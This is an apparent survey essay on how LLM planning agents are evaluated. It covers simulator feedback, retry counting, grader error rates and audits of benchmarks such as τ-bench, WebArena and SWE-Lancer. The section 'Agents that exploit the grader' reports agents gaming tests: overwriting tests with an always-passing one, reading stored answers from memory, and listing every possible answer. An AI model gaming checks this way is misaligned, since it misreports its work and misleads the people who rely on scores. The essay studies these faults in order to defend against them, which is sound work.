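If the simulator returns nothing after each action, the online test is an offline test spread over several turns, because the agent could have written the whole list of actions at the start. If it returns only "success" or "failure", the agent can find out by trial and error which actions are possible. If it also returns the unmet precondition when an action fails, the agent has something to fix, and the score starts to reflect how well it repairs its mistakes. If it returns the whole new state, the agent no longer has to keep track of what it has changed.

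Some simulators return more than this. PyPDDLEngine, described in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), can list every action possible in the current state. An agent that always picks from this list never attempts an impossible action, so a perfect execution rate would not be evidence that it understands preconditions. PyPDDLEngine also reports when the agent has reached the goal. Stein and colleagues end the run when the goal is reached, so their agents can succeed without noticing that they have. But in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests, the agents have to declare that they have finished.

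### Repairing plan C

Suppose an online agent in the kitchen starts like plan C. It picks up the mug, tries to open the cupboard and gets the message "gripper not empty". The message comes too late, because the robot is already stuck with the mug in its gripper. Seeing the full state wouldn't help either, because the agent needed to know the preconditions of "open" before its first step.

Now add an action that puts an object back on the table. The agent can recover:

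1. pick mug
2. open (fails because the gripper is full)
3. put the mug down on the table
4. open
5. pick mug
6. put mug
7. pick plate
8. put plate
9. close

Eight of these actions succeed. The shortest plan still has six, so the efficiency score is 6/8, or 0.75. If the grader counts the failed attempt, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. If an impossible action ends the episode, the agent never gets to step 3 and scores 0.

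The value of feedback therefore depends on whether the agent can undo its mistakes. The kitchen tests foresight when the extra action is unavailable, but an agent that has the action can still do fairly well with little foresight by reading error messages.

### A strict test of online agents

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave their online agents very little feedback. In their October 2026 study, a successful action returns only an acknowledgement, and an impossible one ends the episode. The agent can request the current state at any time but does not receive it automatically.

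The study has 50 tasks in five domains, with eight solvable and two unsolvable tasks in each. Three domains are standard in planning research: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and delivering packages by truck and plane. The other two, assigning traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds, are new. Four models attempted every task once with each of six offline prompting methods and three kinds of online agent, for a total of 1,200 offline and 600 online episodes. VAL checked every episode against the hidden PDDL models.

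These are the success rates on the 40 solvable tasks:

| Model | Offline, plan only | Offline, best method | Online, best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

Every model did worse online than offline. The comparison slightly favours offline planning because it takes the best of six offline methods but the best of only three online agents. However, the online agents also scored 5 to 17.5 points below the simplest offline prompt. The gap appeared in all five domains.

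The online agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted at all, it never checked the state. The agents had been warned in their instructions that an impossible action would end the episode, and advised to check the state when unsure.

Plain ReAct was the best agent for every model. Reflexion also wrote itself a short lesson after each malformed call, and a third agent used another call to the same model to review each proposed action. This critic had access only to the history of the episode, not the state itself, and impossible actions ended almost as many episodes as with ReAct (66%, compared with 67%). Every rejected proposal also counted as a call, so 15% of the episodes on solvable tasks ran out of calls with the critic, compared with 0.6% for ReAct alone.

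Agents recognised that a task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). Of the 22 offline successes, 13 came from a single task in which the robot could never pick anything up. Agents wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 episodes. Their errors on unsolvable tasks therefore came more from a general tendency not to declare tasks impossible than from an inability to tell the two kinds apart.

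### Why acting online need not be harder

It may seem natural that online planning is harder when one mistake ends the episode. But an invalid offline plan fails too, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that their online setting puts agents at no disadvantage. Take any offline planner and build an online agent from it as follows:

1. The agent makes four queries, which return the task overview, the objects, the possible actions and the current state. Together these contain everything in the offline task description.
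2. It passes this information to the offline planner and gets back a complete plan $\pi$.
3. It carries out the actions of $\pi$ in order.
4. It declares that it has finished.

If $\pi$ is valid, every action succeeds, because the simulator is deterministic and starts from the same state as in the offline test. The agent reaches the same goal state in the same number of actions, so it gets the same efficiency score. If the offline planner correctly labels the task unsolvable, the agent does too. If the offline planner fails, it scores 0, and the online agent can't score lower.

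The only other requirement is that the calls fit within the budget. For a solvable task this means

$$4 + |\pi| + 1 \le \max(20, 3L^*)$$

where $L^*$ is again the length of the shortest valid plan. In the kitchen, plan A would take 11 of the 20 calls. Every successful offline plan in the study fitted its budget.

The proof shows that such an agent exists, but an LLM with the same tools may behave differently. GPT-4o's drop from 77.5% to 40% must therefore come from how the agents worked and how the researchers set them up. The agents rarely looked at the state, but that can't be the whole explanation, because offline planners never look at it. The researchers think a more likely cause is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it directly, because none of the three online agents had to write a full plan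 first.

There are other reasons not to read too much into the 40%. The researchers deliberately chose older models without built-in long reasoning because the prompting methods were designed for them. They ran each combination once, and with 40 solvable tasks the 95% intervals are wide (65–90% for the best offline result and 25–55% for the best online one). Most importantly, agents couldn't continue after an impossible action, so they had no chance to recover. The study therefore measures how well agents avoid a first mistake, which matters in a hospital, but is weak evidence about how well they use error messages.

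### When the agent can continue

When an action failed, Stein and colleagues told the agent which precondition was unmet and let it continue. They found that this feedback helped GPT-4o substantially, especially on harder problems. On 80 larger tasks from four domains, GPT-4o with written reasoning solved 17 offline and 66 online. Without written reasoning, it solved 29 offline and 55 online.

The benefit varied a lot between domains. With written reasoning, GPT-4o's number of tasks solved, out of 20 smaller ones in each domain, rose from 0 to 18 in a domain about rovers but only from 15 to 18 in Blocksworld.

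An earlier household study had more mixed results. In *Grounding LLMs For Robot Task Planning Using Closed-loop State Feedback* (Bhat, Kaypak and colleagues, 2024), one LLM wrote a plan and another turned each step into a VirtualHome command. When a command failed, the planning LLM received the error message and rewrote the plan from that step onwards. With GPT-4, feedback raised the success rate from 38% to 54%, but the average share of goal conditions met hardly changed (70% without feedback and 69% with it). The test had only ten tasks, each run five times. Bhat and colleagues also warn that an agent can get stuck in a loop if its new plan repeats the failed step.

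Revising a plan after each step can also hurt performance. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared agents that followed a fixed plan with agents that updated the rest of the plan as they went. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, updating raised the scores of all three LLMs tested by 4 to 11 points. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, it raised one model's score by about 2 points and lowered the other two by 6 and 8 points.

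### Small and large models in a smart home

*SMH-Bench* (June 2026) tested 13 models in two settings. In the direct setting, the model gets a summary of the whole home and the user's request, and must give its final answer at once. The simulator then carries out any commands. In the interactive setting, the model starts with little more than a list of rooms and devices. It has to look up the rest, and it sees the result of each query and command before choosing the next.

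| Model | Direct | Interactive | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 45.9% | 56.5% | +10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.2% | 64.3% | +15.1 |
| GLM-5 | 59.7% | 70.6% | +10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 84.1% | +7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 79.6% | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 85.2% | +1.7 |

The three Qwen models, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters, allow the cleanest comparison by size. Interaction helped the two small ones a lot and the large one hardly at all. Across all 13 models, the score in the direct setting predicts well which models benefit. Seven models scored below 70% in that setting, and six of them gained at least six points from interaction. Of the six that scored above 70%, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than two points.

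This pattern suggests that interaction partly makes up for weak reasoning. A test with DeepSeek-V3.2 supports this. Turning off the model's extended thinking lowered its score by 18.3 points in the direct setting but only 7.3 in the interactive one.

However, the two settings also differ in what the model knows at the start, so feedback may not explain the whole gain. The benefit also depends on the type of request. More than half of Claude's gain came from ambiguous requests, on which 12 of the 13 models improved. On requests to set up an automation, seven of the 13 did worse when they could interact, and GPT-5.4 fell from 65.3% to 49.3%. *SMH-Bench* attributes such losses to early errors that carry over into later steps. The delay before an automation takes effect may also contribute, because the agent gets no feedback on whether its rule does what the user wanted.

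### Commands that fail without an error

Seo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SimuHome*, looked at delayed effects more closely. Their smart-home simulator updates each room's temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second of simulated time. If the user wants the kitchen light on when the dishwasher finishes, the grader fast-forwards to that moment and checks the light.

Timing can affect the grade even for simple commands. Although told to make changes immediately, GPT-4.1 often set lights to change over two or three seconds, and the grader checked the brightness straight away. Allowing a three-second delay raised GPT-4.1's success rate on vague requests such as "it feels sticky" from 44% to 62%.

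The grader also checks the log for certain queries. For instance, an agent fails if it controls a device in a room without first looking up which devices are there, even if the final state is correct. The agents in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study usually skipped this lookup.

The simulator tells the agent when an immediate command fails, but not when a scheduled one does. For example, a robot vacuum has to be on before it can switch to mopping. If the agent gives the mopping command immediately while the vacuum is off, it gets an error and can turn the vacuum on. If it schedules the command for later, the simulator only confirms that it has saved the schedule. If the vacuum is still off at the set time, the command fails and the agent never finds out. Seo and colleagues based this design on real smart-home platforms, which work this way because a device's state may change before the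 command runs.

Scheduling was the hardest part of the 600-episode benchmark. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 84% of feasible immediate commands but only 34–50% of feasible scheduling tasks, depending on the type. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting, scored 86% and 56–72%, respectively.

Missing feedback seems to be an important reason. More than 40% of the successful episodes with immediate commands included a rejected call that the agent then corrected. The researchers also tested whether GPT-4.1 could recover from its scheduling failures:

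- When they asked it to review its own schedule, it recovered from at most 18.5% of failures on tasks tied to an event, such as a dishwasher finishing. On tasks where several devices had to finish together, it recovered from none.
- When the system immediately reported that the scheduled commands had failed, it recovered from 55–67%, depending on the type of task.

Seo and colleagues treat the second result as an upper bound, because a real home has no system that reliably detects every such failure. With the report, the agent also gets a second attempt and learns that its first was wrong, which is useful information in itself. Scheduling is also harder for other reasons. About a quarter of GPT-4.1's errors on feasible scheduling tasks were mistakes about time.

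The benchmark also suggests that the 8.9% detection rate for unsolvable tasks may not apply to newer models. GPT-5.1 rejected every impossible request tied to a single time and 92% of those tied to an event, but only 44% of those that involved coordinating several devices. GPT-4.1 rejected 12%, 34% and 32%, respectively. The comparison with the 8.9% figure is rough because the tasks are different and an LLM judged the answers.

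### Counting attempts

In Göbel and colleagues' March 2026 study, feedback made almost no difference to the number of problems solved. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried 102 Blocksworld problems, with 180 seconds for each. It solved 65 (63.7%) when planning offline. When it used PyPDDLEngine to choose one action at a time and see each new state, it solved 68 (66.7%) and used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. The study ran each method only once, so the difference of three problems could easily be chance.

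The researchers' explanation is that PyPDDLEngine shows whether an action worked but not whether it brought the agent closer to the goal. In six cases the agent gave up after judging the problem unsolvable, but the offline method found a valid plan in four of them. The researchers suggest adding an estimate of the distance to the goal but haven't tested this.

I think the way they counted attempts matters at least as much. The offline method could try again.

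Whenever the validator rejected a plan, Haiku started again with no information about what had gone wrong, until a plan passed or the time ran out. The median number of attempts on the problems it solved was two, so at most 32 of the 65 solutions came on the first attempt. If the test had allowed only one attempt, the offline method would have scored at most 31%, and the 66.7% for step-by-step planning would have made feedback appear to give a large advantage.

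The effect of retries is easy to calculate if attempts are independent. If each succeeds with probability $p$ and the agent may try until a validator accepts one, the chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.3$, the chance of at least one success is 30% for one attempt and 83% for five. Real attempts at the same problem aren't independent, since some problems are much harder for a model than others. On the problems Haiku failed offline, the median was 15 attempts.

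Extra attempts can also make a method look better than it is. Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld with several ways of organising a plan. The best of three of these, which splits the task into subgoals, solved 84.0% of the tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of the three methods solved it raised the figure to 89.8%, but retrying the subgoal method three times raised it to 96.3%. The gain from combining methods may therefore come from the extra attempts rather than from choosing the right method for each task.

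Limits on online agents vary just as much:

| Study | Limit | After an impossible action |
|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | twice the steps in a conventional planner's plan | the agent continues |
| Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues | 20 calls or three times the shortest plan, whichever is larger | the episode ends |
| Göbel and colleagues | 180 seconds | the agent continues and may reset |
| Bhat and colleagues | three rewrites of the plan | the agent rewrites the plan, or skips the step if it has no rewrites left |

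Success rates from different rows can't be compared directly, so a study should report the success rate after the first attempt as well as the last, and what the agent learned between attempts. It should also state whether the agent or the grader decided when to stop, because an agent in real use may have no validator to reject its bad plans. Finally, it should give the limit's unit (actions, calls, seconds or tokens) and state whether failed actions and queries count towards the limit.

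The grader also needs a rule for counting actions taken before a reset. In the original kitchen, where the robot can't put the mug down, a reset would let the agent that started like plan C return to the start and carry out plan A. Its efficiency score is 1 if the grader counts only the final plan, but 0.75 if the grader counts all eight attempted actions, including the two before the reset. Ignoring the earlier actions is reasonable when the agent plans in a simulator before acting, but would be misleading for a robot that is already holding a real mug.

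## When the simulator's verdict is wrong

A simulator can fail a correct plan or pass a wrong one. Researchers who audit benchmarks keep finding both mistakes. Together, these mistakes can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on how good the agent is.

### How the two errors combine

Let $s$ be the share of tasks an agent truly solves. Let $r$ be the false-reject rate, the share of correct results that the grader fails, and $f$ the false-accept rate, the share of wrong results that it passes. The measured success rate is

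$$m = s(1 - r) + (1 - s)f$$

The first term counts the true successes that the grader passes, and the second counts the failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose $r = 0.05$ and $f = 0.10$.

| True success | Correct results passed | Wrong results passed | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 6% | 44% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 1% | 86.5% |

The weaker agent scores too high because it produces many wrong results that the grader can pass by mistake. The stronger agent scores too low because it produces few wrong results and more correct ones that the grader can reject by mistake. The two errors cancel out only when $s = f/(r+f)$, which is 67% here.

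The errors also multiply the gap between agents' scores by $1 - r - f$, so the 50-point gap in the table becomes 42.5 points. The better agent still scores higher as long as $r + f$ is below 1 and both agents face the same $r$ and $f$. But these rates often differ between agents, even on the same tasks. For example, a strict grader rejects more correct results from an agent that finds unusual solutions.

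### An audit of ten benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for benchmark authors and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. The checklist covers whether an agent needs the ability being tested to solve a task, and whether passing means the agent solved the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws of the first kind, seven had flaws of the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

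Zhu and colleagues' best-known finding concerns τ-bench, where an agent can pass a task that calls for a refusal by leaving the database unchanged. An agent that stopped immediately without doing anything passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, while GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. Another agent, which only printed all the data it had, reached 40% and 9.6%, because a few tasks only require a certain piece of text to appear in the answer.

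The do-nothing agent never helps a customer, so its $s$ is 0 and its whole score consists of false accepts ($f = 0.38$). GPT-4o's $f$ must be lower, since it could hardly have scored below 38% otherwise. GPT-4o often failed by making a wrong change to the database, which the grader catches. The false-accept rate therefore depends on both the grader and how the agent fails.

Zhu and colleagues found other large errors:

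| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the input | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | loose text matching and an unvalidated LLM judge | 1.4–5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (desktop software), browser tasks | real websites changed after the release | 28 points too low |

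In one WebArena task, the LLM judge passed an answer giving two travel times that add up to 53 minutes, although the correct time was 63. In OSWorld, website changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%). A 28-point drop in the agent's score is probably an upper limit on the effect, because the agent would have lost that much only if it could have solved all 13.

### Missing tools and missing rules

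Some tasks are impossible because the simulator lacks something the agent needs. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to an office-work benchmark, describes tasks in which the agent had to assign a job to the person with the fewest or most jobs. The search tool returned at most five results and no tool listed the staff, so the agent could not identify that person. The Terminal-Bench release notes (2026) list eight command-line tasks whose limits on computing resources were too tight for at least one working solution to finish reliably.

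Failures on impossible tasks lower $s$ itself. Strictly, they are not false rejects, since the agent did fail. If 5% of tasks are impossible, a perfect agent scores 95%.

A simulator that doesn't enforce every rule can accept a plan that breaks one. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) compares the shop and airline tasks in τ²-bench. The shop's software has 32 checks on what the agent enters, and once the agent modifies an order, the order's new status blocks further changes. The airline's software has 18 checks, and the policy document warns that the software doesn't check whether a customer is eligible for a cancellation or compensation. An agent that breaks one of these eligibility rules gets no error, so only the final comparison of databases can catch the mistake.

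Real booking systems may well work this way, but the grade then depends entirely on whether the test's author worked out the correct final database.

A goal test can also omit a requirement, as with the forgotten baking powder in SIMMER's audit. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating graders automatically, found that an official grader for an option-pricing task never checked when the option should be exercised. The goal notation in Li, Zhao and colleagues' household benchmark can express the order of events, but they hadn't implemented an operator for a condition that must hold throughout, such as a door staying locked.

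### Goal tests that are too loose or too strict

One way to find a loose test is to damage a correct solution and see whether it still passes. *Veritas* did this with DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, by deleting one block of changes from the reference solution. The damaged solution still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks, though some of the deleted blocks may have been unnecessary, so the number of faulty tests could be lower. Another grader was meant to penalise wrong genes in a list but counted only the correct ones, so an agent could add any number of wrong genes without losing marks.

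In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for tests that are too strict by reviewing 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two LLMs judged every run, and two groups of people judged 104 of them, including all the runs on which the LLMs disagreed.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Correct result rejected | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
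| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In total, 15.3% of the failures were wrong verdicts (95% interval: 10.4–22.0%). One WebArena agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. One broken OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

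The false-reject rate $r$ is the share of correct results that the simulator scored as failures, so it differs from the 10.7%, which is the share of failures that were really successes. If an agent has a measured score of 40% with no false accepts, and 10.7% of its failures were really successes, its true score is 46.4% and $r$ is 14%.

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they couldn't find false accepts. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a test of automatic graders for web agents, includes human verdicts on both passes and failures. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that on this test, 83.8% of the runs passed by the benchmarks' own rule-based graders were real successes, but the graders passed only 55.9% of the real successes. The success rate the graders measured was therefore about two-thirds of the rate based on human verdicts (55.9 / 83.8).

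The graders for WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, did much better. Every run they passed was a real success, and they passed 91.9% of the successful runs. WorkArena checks specific records in the software, whereas WebArena often has to match text that an agent wrote. That difference probably explains much of the gap.

### Wrong answers and unclear instructions

Sometimes the grader works as intended but the stored result is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench. In one shop task, the reference solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. An airline task required booking passengers under the wrong first names. In *WorkBench Revisited*, one task's prompt ruled out meetings that end after 18:00, but the reference moved a meeting so that it ended at 18:30, so an agent that correctly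 refused got no credit.

Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail, such as which credit card to charge. Some of their repairs allow several final results, such as a booking with either no bags or three free ones, and others allow the same changes to be made in different orders. The second kind probably matters less, because τ-bench compares final databases, and changing the order often leaves the same database.

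In other cases the task and the test contradict each other. A Terminal-Bench task required a query for the database system PostgreSQL, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. The dispute over how NATURAL PLAN counts travel days was also about something the prompt left out.

Policies are harder to repair. The airline's policy lets an agent compensate a customer for a delay after confirming the facts and "changing or cancelling" the reservation. Cuadron and colleagues take this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets nothing, so they treat a reference answer in which the agent pays such a customer as a mistake. Cao considers the clause ambiguous and thinks the reference answer follows one of two defensible readings. In the two tasks where Cao found this problem, agents usually withheld the payment, and only one of 24 runs passed.

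If Cao is right, changing the stored answer swaps one arbitrary choice for another. In the newer τ³-bench, for example, the policy lets passengers with basic economy tickets upgrade, and passengers with other tickets change flights, but doesn't state whether someone may upgrade in order to change flights. According to Cao, one task allows this and another forbids it, with the difference written into the customers' instructions. Stating the rule in the policy would have settled both tasks.

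Experts can't always determine the right answer either. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected set of data-processing tasks, specialists reviewed 30 columns of results that seemed to have wrong reference values. On average, two specialists agreed only 57.8% of the time, so the researchers removed the columns from the benchmark.

### Agents that exploit the grader

An agent can also get a false accept by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In SWE-Lancer, an agent with access to the tests could replace them with one that always passes. In KernelBench, the correct results stayed in the computer's memory, where an agent's program could read them. More simply, an agent can list every possible answer and pass a test that only checks whether the right one appears somewhere in the text.

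In the first table, strong agents scored too low because they had few failures for the grader to pass. Exploitation can reverse this pattern. Finding a weakness in a grader also takes skill, so $f$ may rise with ability. With $r = 0.05$ and $f = 0.10$, an agent with a true success rate of 70% scores 69.5%. If it learns to get 80% of its failures past the grader, it scores 90.5%.

The main defence is to keep the tests and stored answers where the agent can't read or change them. Zhu and colleagues also recommend clearing everything left over from earlier runs.

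### How corrections changed the scores

Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on the original τ-bench and on their corrected version, averaging three runs each.

| Model | Airline: original | Airline: corrected | Shop: original | Shop: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

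GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the correction. No single pair of $r$ and $f$ can explain that, because equal error rates would have kept the order the same. If the corrected scores are right and the original grader had no false accepts, $r$ was 43% for GPT-5, 29% for Claude and 16% for Qwen. These estimates are rough because the corrected version also gives fuller instructions, which may have made some tasks easier.

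Cao's results suggest the same. On the seven airline tasks affected by ambiguous policies, GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of runs, compared with 64.5% on the other tasks. The two other models scored only about five points lower on the affected tasks. GPT-5 tried workarounds most often, and comparing a run with a single stored answer may reject them. The evidence is limited because each model had only 28 runs on those seven tasks.

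Yano and colleagues found that repairing faulty tasks raised the scores of strong models, while counting empty and malformed outputs as failures lowered the scores of small ones, such as Qwen3.5-4B. The original benchmark therefore overrated weak models and underrated strong ones, as in the first table. The switch from English to Japanese in the repaired tasks probably doesn't explain the rise, since models tended to do worse in Japanese on the tasks that needed no repair.

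Auditors disagree about how much of τ-bench is faulty. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems, and its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, reports results without them. Cao counts seven tasks affected by loopholes and notes that τ³-bench changed 29 tasks, including all seven. The counts cover different kinds of fault, and they aren't fully independent, because Sierra's *τ³-Bench* credits many of its changes to outside audits.

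Other benchmarks have needed repairs on a similar scale. Terminal-Bench fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026, and the largest gain in score was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 WebArena tasks, including one with the wrong number of orders. *WebArena Verified* reviewed all 812 tasks and replaced loose text matching with stricter comparisons that still allow for differences in format. This cut false rejects by about 11% for the one agent tested.

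### An LLM as the simulator

A tester can measure how accurately an LLM predicts the results of actions by carrying out the same actions in an environment that already has a working simulator and comparing the results with the predictions.

*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models simulate an environment while they plan. DeepSeek-R1 could simulate and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, but its simulation accuracy and success rate both fell sharply in the household simulator ALFWorld. Yu and colleagues conclude that poor simulation holds planning back. That is plausible, but two environments can't establish it, and ALFWorld is harder in other ways. For instance, the agent can see the whole Sokoban grid but not everything in the house. An LLM that grades plans could be given the full state, so it might do better than DeepSeek-R1 did.

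*SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) applies an LLM simulator to industrial maintenance. After an agent has written a plan, the simulator predicts the outcome of the first step, then of the first two, and so on. The system stops when a second LLM judges that the predicted outcome already answers the user's question. Over 261 scenarios, this cut the number of executed tasks from 1,061 to 623, and the share of tasks accomplished rose from 63.8% to 70.6%. Without the simulator, the share was 66.5%, but on only 139 scenarios, so the comparison is weak evidence that the predictions helped. The comparison also doesn't show how often the predictions were right, which matters because the system returns the predicted outcome as its answer when it stops early.

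When an LLM acts as the simulator, its small errors add up over a long plan, as an agent's do. If it predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it gets all 22 steps of a ten-object plan right only 64% of the time. Some errors don't change the verdict because they concern facts that the goal doesn't mention.

Neither study tests whether an LLM simulator ranks agents correctly, and it could rank them wrongly if it shares an agent's mistake. Suppose the simulator lets the kitchen robot open the cupboard with a full gripper. An agent that makes the same mistake passes with plan C, and an agent that avoids it gains no advantage. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to share such a mistake, so an LLM may be a poor simulator for testing itself. LLM verdicts can also be inconsistent. *Veritas* found that an LLM judge in one benchmark changed its verdict on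 identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

A safer option is to have the LLM write the transition model once, so that people can check it and an ordinary program can apply it. Li, Zhao and colleagues test how well LLMs do this for VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. They compare the LLM's preconditions and effects with human-written ones, then check whether a conventional planner can solve tasks using the LLM's version. The planner can reveal a missing effect, because the task may become unsolvable, but not a missing precondition, which only makes the task easier.

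### From the simulator to real use

A grader can apply its rules perfectly and still give a misleading score if real use differs from the simulation. The most direct test is to run the same agents on the same tasks in both settings and compare their scores and rankings. The evidence in this section is less direct because it comes from making a simulation more realistic or from using live websites.

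Sierra's τ³-Bench includes a version of the customer-service tasks in which the customer phones the agent. With clear audio and no interruptions, voice agents from three providers solved 31–51% of the tasks. With accents, background noise, a poor connection and interruptions, they solved 26–38%. Many of the failures began when the agent misheard a name or an email address and couldn't verify the customer. A text simulator leaves this problem out, however good its model of the airline is. Text agents without extended reasoning solved about 54%, which would have been a poor forecast for noisy calls. (The text and voice agents used different models, so audio doesn't explain the whole difference.)

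A lower score in real use matters less if the agents' ranking stays the same, since a company could still choose the best one. Sierra gives only ranges for the three providers, so its figures don't show whether noise changed the ranking. The household planner NL2HLTL2PLAN is a more worrying case because its plans worked on a simplified grid but never in AI2-THOR.

Dong and colleagues count five AssistantBench tasks as broken because of obstacles on live websites, such as a search engine that returned an error and a test meant to block automated visitors. Removing these tasks is fair if the aim is to measure planning, but it makes the score a worse guide to how often the agent will succeed in practice, because a real user's agent would meet the same obstacles.

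### Finding the errors

The first check is to run a known-good plan for every task. If the plan fails, the task or the grader is broken. This takes little effort once the plans exist, but it tests only one route, and an author who has misread the task may make the same mistake in both the plan and the grader. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service benchmark with emotional customers, replayed its reference solutions and also had people read all 580 tasks, who found 101 that needed correcting. A person also solved some of the tasks that every model had failed, showing that those tasks were possible.

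Plans that should fail are just as useful. An empty plan would have exposed τ-bench's 38% before anyone published a score. Random plans show whether an agent can pass by luck. In the kitchen, only 2 of the 46,656 possible lists of six actions are valid, so a grader that passed random lists noticeably more often would be faulty. A tester can also remove a single step from a good plan. Each of the six versions of plan A with one step removed should fail, and a grader that passes any of them is probably missing a rule or goal condition.

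Some errors are found only when people read the verdicts, and those people need rules for when to overturn one. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) blames the benchmark for a failure only if the agent followed the policy and reasonably met the customer's request, and a fault in the task best explains the result. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) requires evidence that the agent met the requirements, preferably from the state of the environment, and doesn't accept the agent's own claim as evidence. It reports the original score beside the corrected one.

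That audit reviewed every failure, so its corrections could only raise scores. A fair sample has to include passes too. If a share $a$ of the passes and a share $b$ of the failures turn out to be wrong, the estimated true success rate is

$$s = m(1 - a) + (1 - m)b$$

If 10% of passes and 20% of failures are wrong, a measured score of 60% is corrected to 62%. Zhu and colleagues set $a$ and $b$ equal. Their example is BIRD, a benchmark of database queries in which 11.65% of sampled reference queries were wrong. At that rate, a measured 60% becomes 57.7%. But a wrong reference query probably causes many more correct answers to fail than wrong answers to pass, so the true score is probably above 60%.

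The sample also has to be large enough. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 WorkArena failures, but if 10% of the verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

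## Costs, coverage and mixed grading

Building a grader and finding its errors both take people's time. Simulators and reference answers need different kinds of work, and each can grade some tasks that the other can't.

| | Reference answers | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Work done once | a comparison rule | the transition model |
| Work for each task | one or more correct answers | a start state and goal conditions |
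| Time to grade a plan | almost none | milliseconds to minutes |
| Same verdict every time | yes, with a fixed rule | yes, if it is deterministic and resets fully |
| Security | nothing runs | isolation, if the actions are real |
| Poor fit | tasks with many valid plans | results that no program can test |

### What someone has to write

Li, Zhao and colleagues' counts for their household benchmark allow a rough comparison between the number of statements for a simulator and the number of steps in reference plans. For VirtualHome, the simulator uses 957 statements, made up of 99 preconditions and 57 effects for 33 actions, plus 801 goals. The 338 reference plans for the same tasks have 2,960 steps. For BEHAVIOR, the simulator uses 808 statements and the reference plans have 1,460 steps.

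These counts understate the work of building a simulator. A person can record a plan by doing the task, but every precondition takes thought and testing. Li, Zhao and colleagues also had to program the BEHAVIOR simulator and revise the VirtualHome one. However, the transition model only has to be built once. Another 338 similar tasks would need about 2,960 more reference steps, but only about 801 more goals.

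A finished simulator can also help produce tasks. Seo and colleagues modelled 17 types of smart-home device, and a program then generated start states and goals that respected the devices' rules. GPT-5 mini turned the goals into requests, and two graduate students checked all 600.

Reference grading still covers more cases with less work. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares the structure of single calls with stored ones. This method scales to thousands of functions because nobody has to build a working version of each. Among smart-home benchmarks, HomeBench compares calls with stored sequences and has 170,000 examples, according to *SMH-Bench*. By comparison, SimuHome has 600 tasks and SMH-Bench has 1,100.

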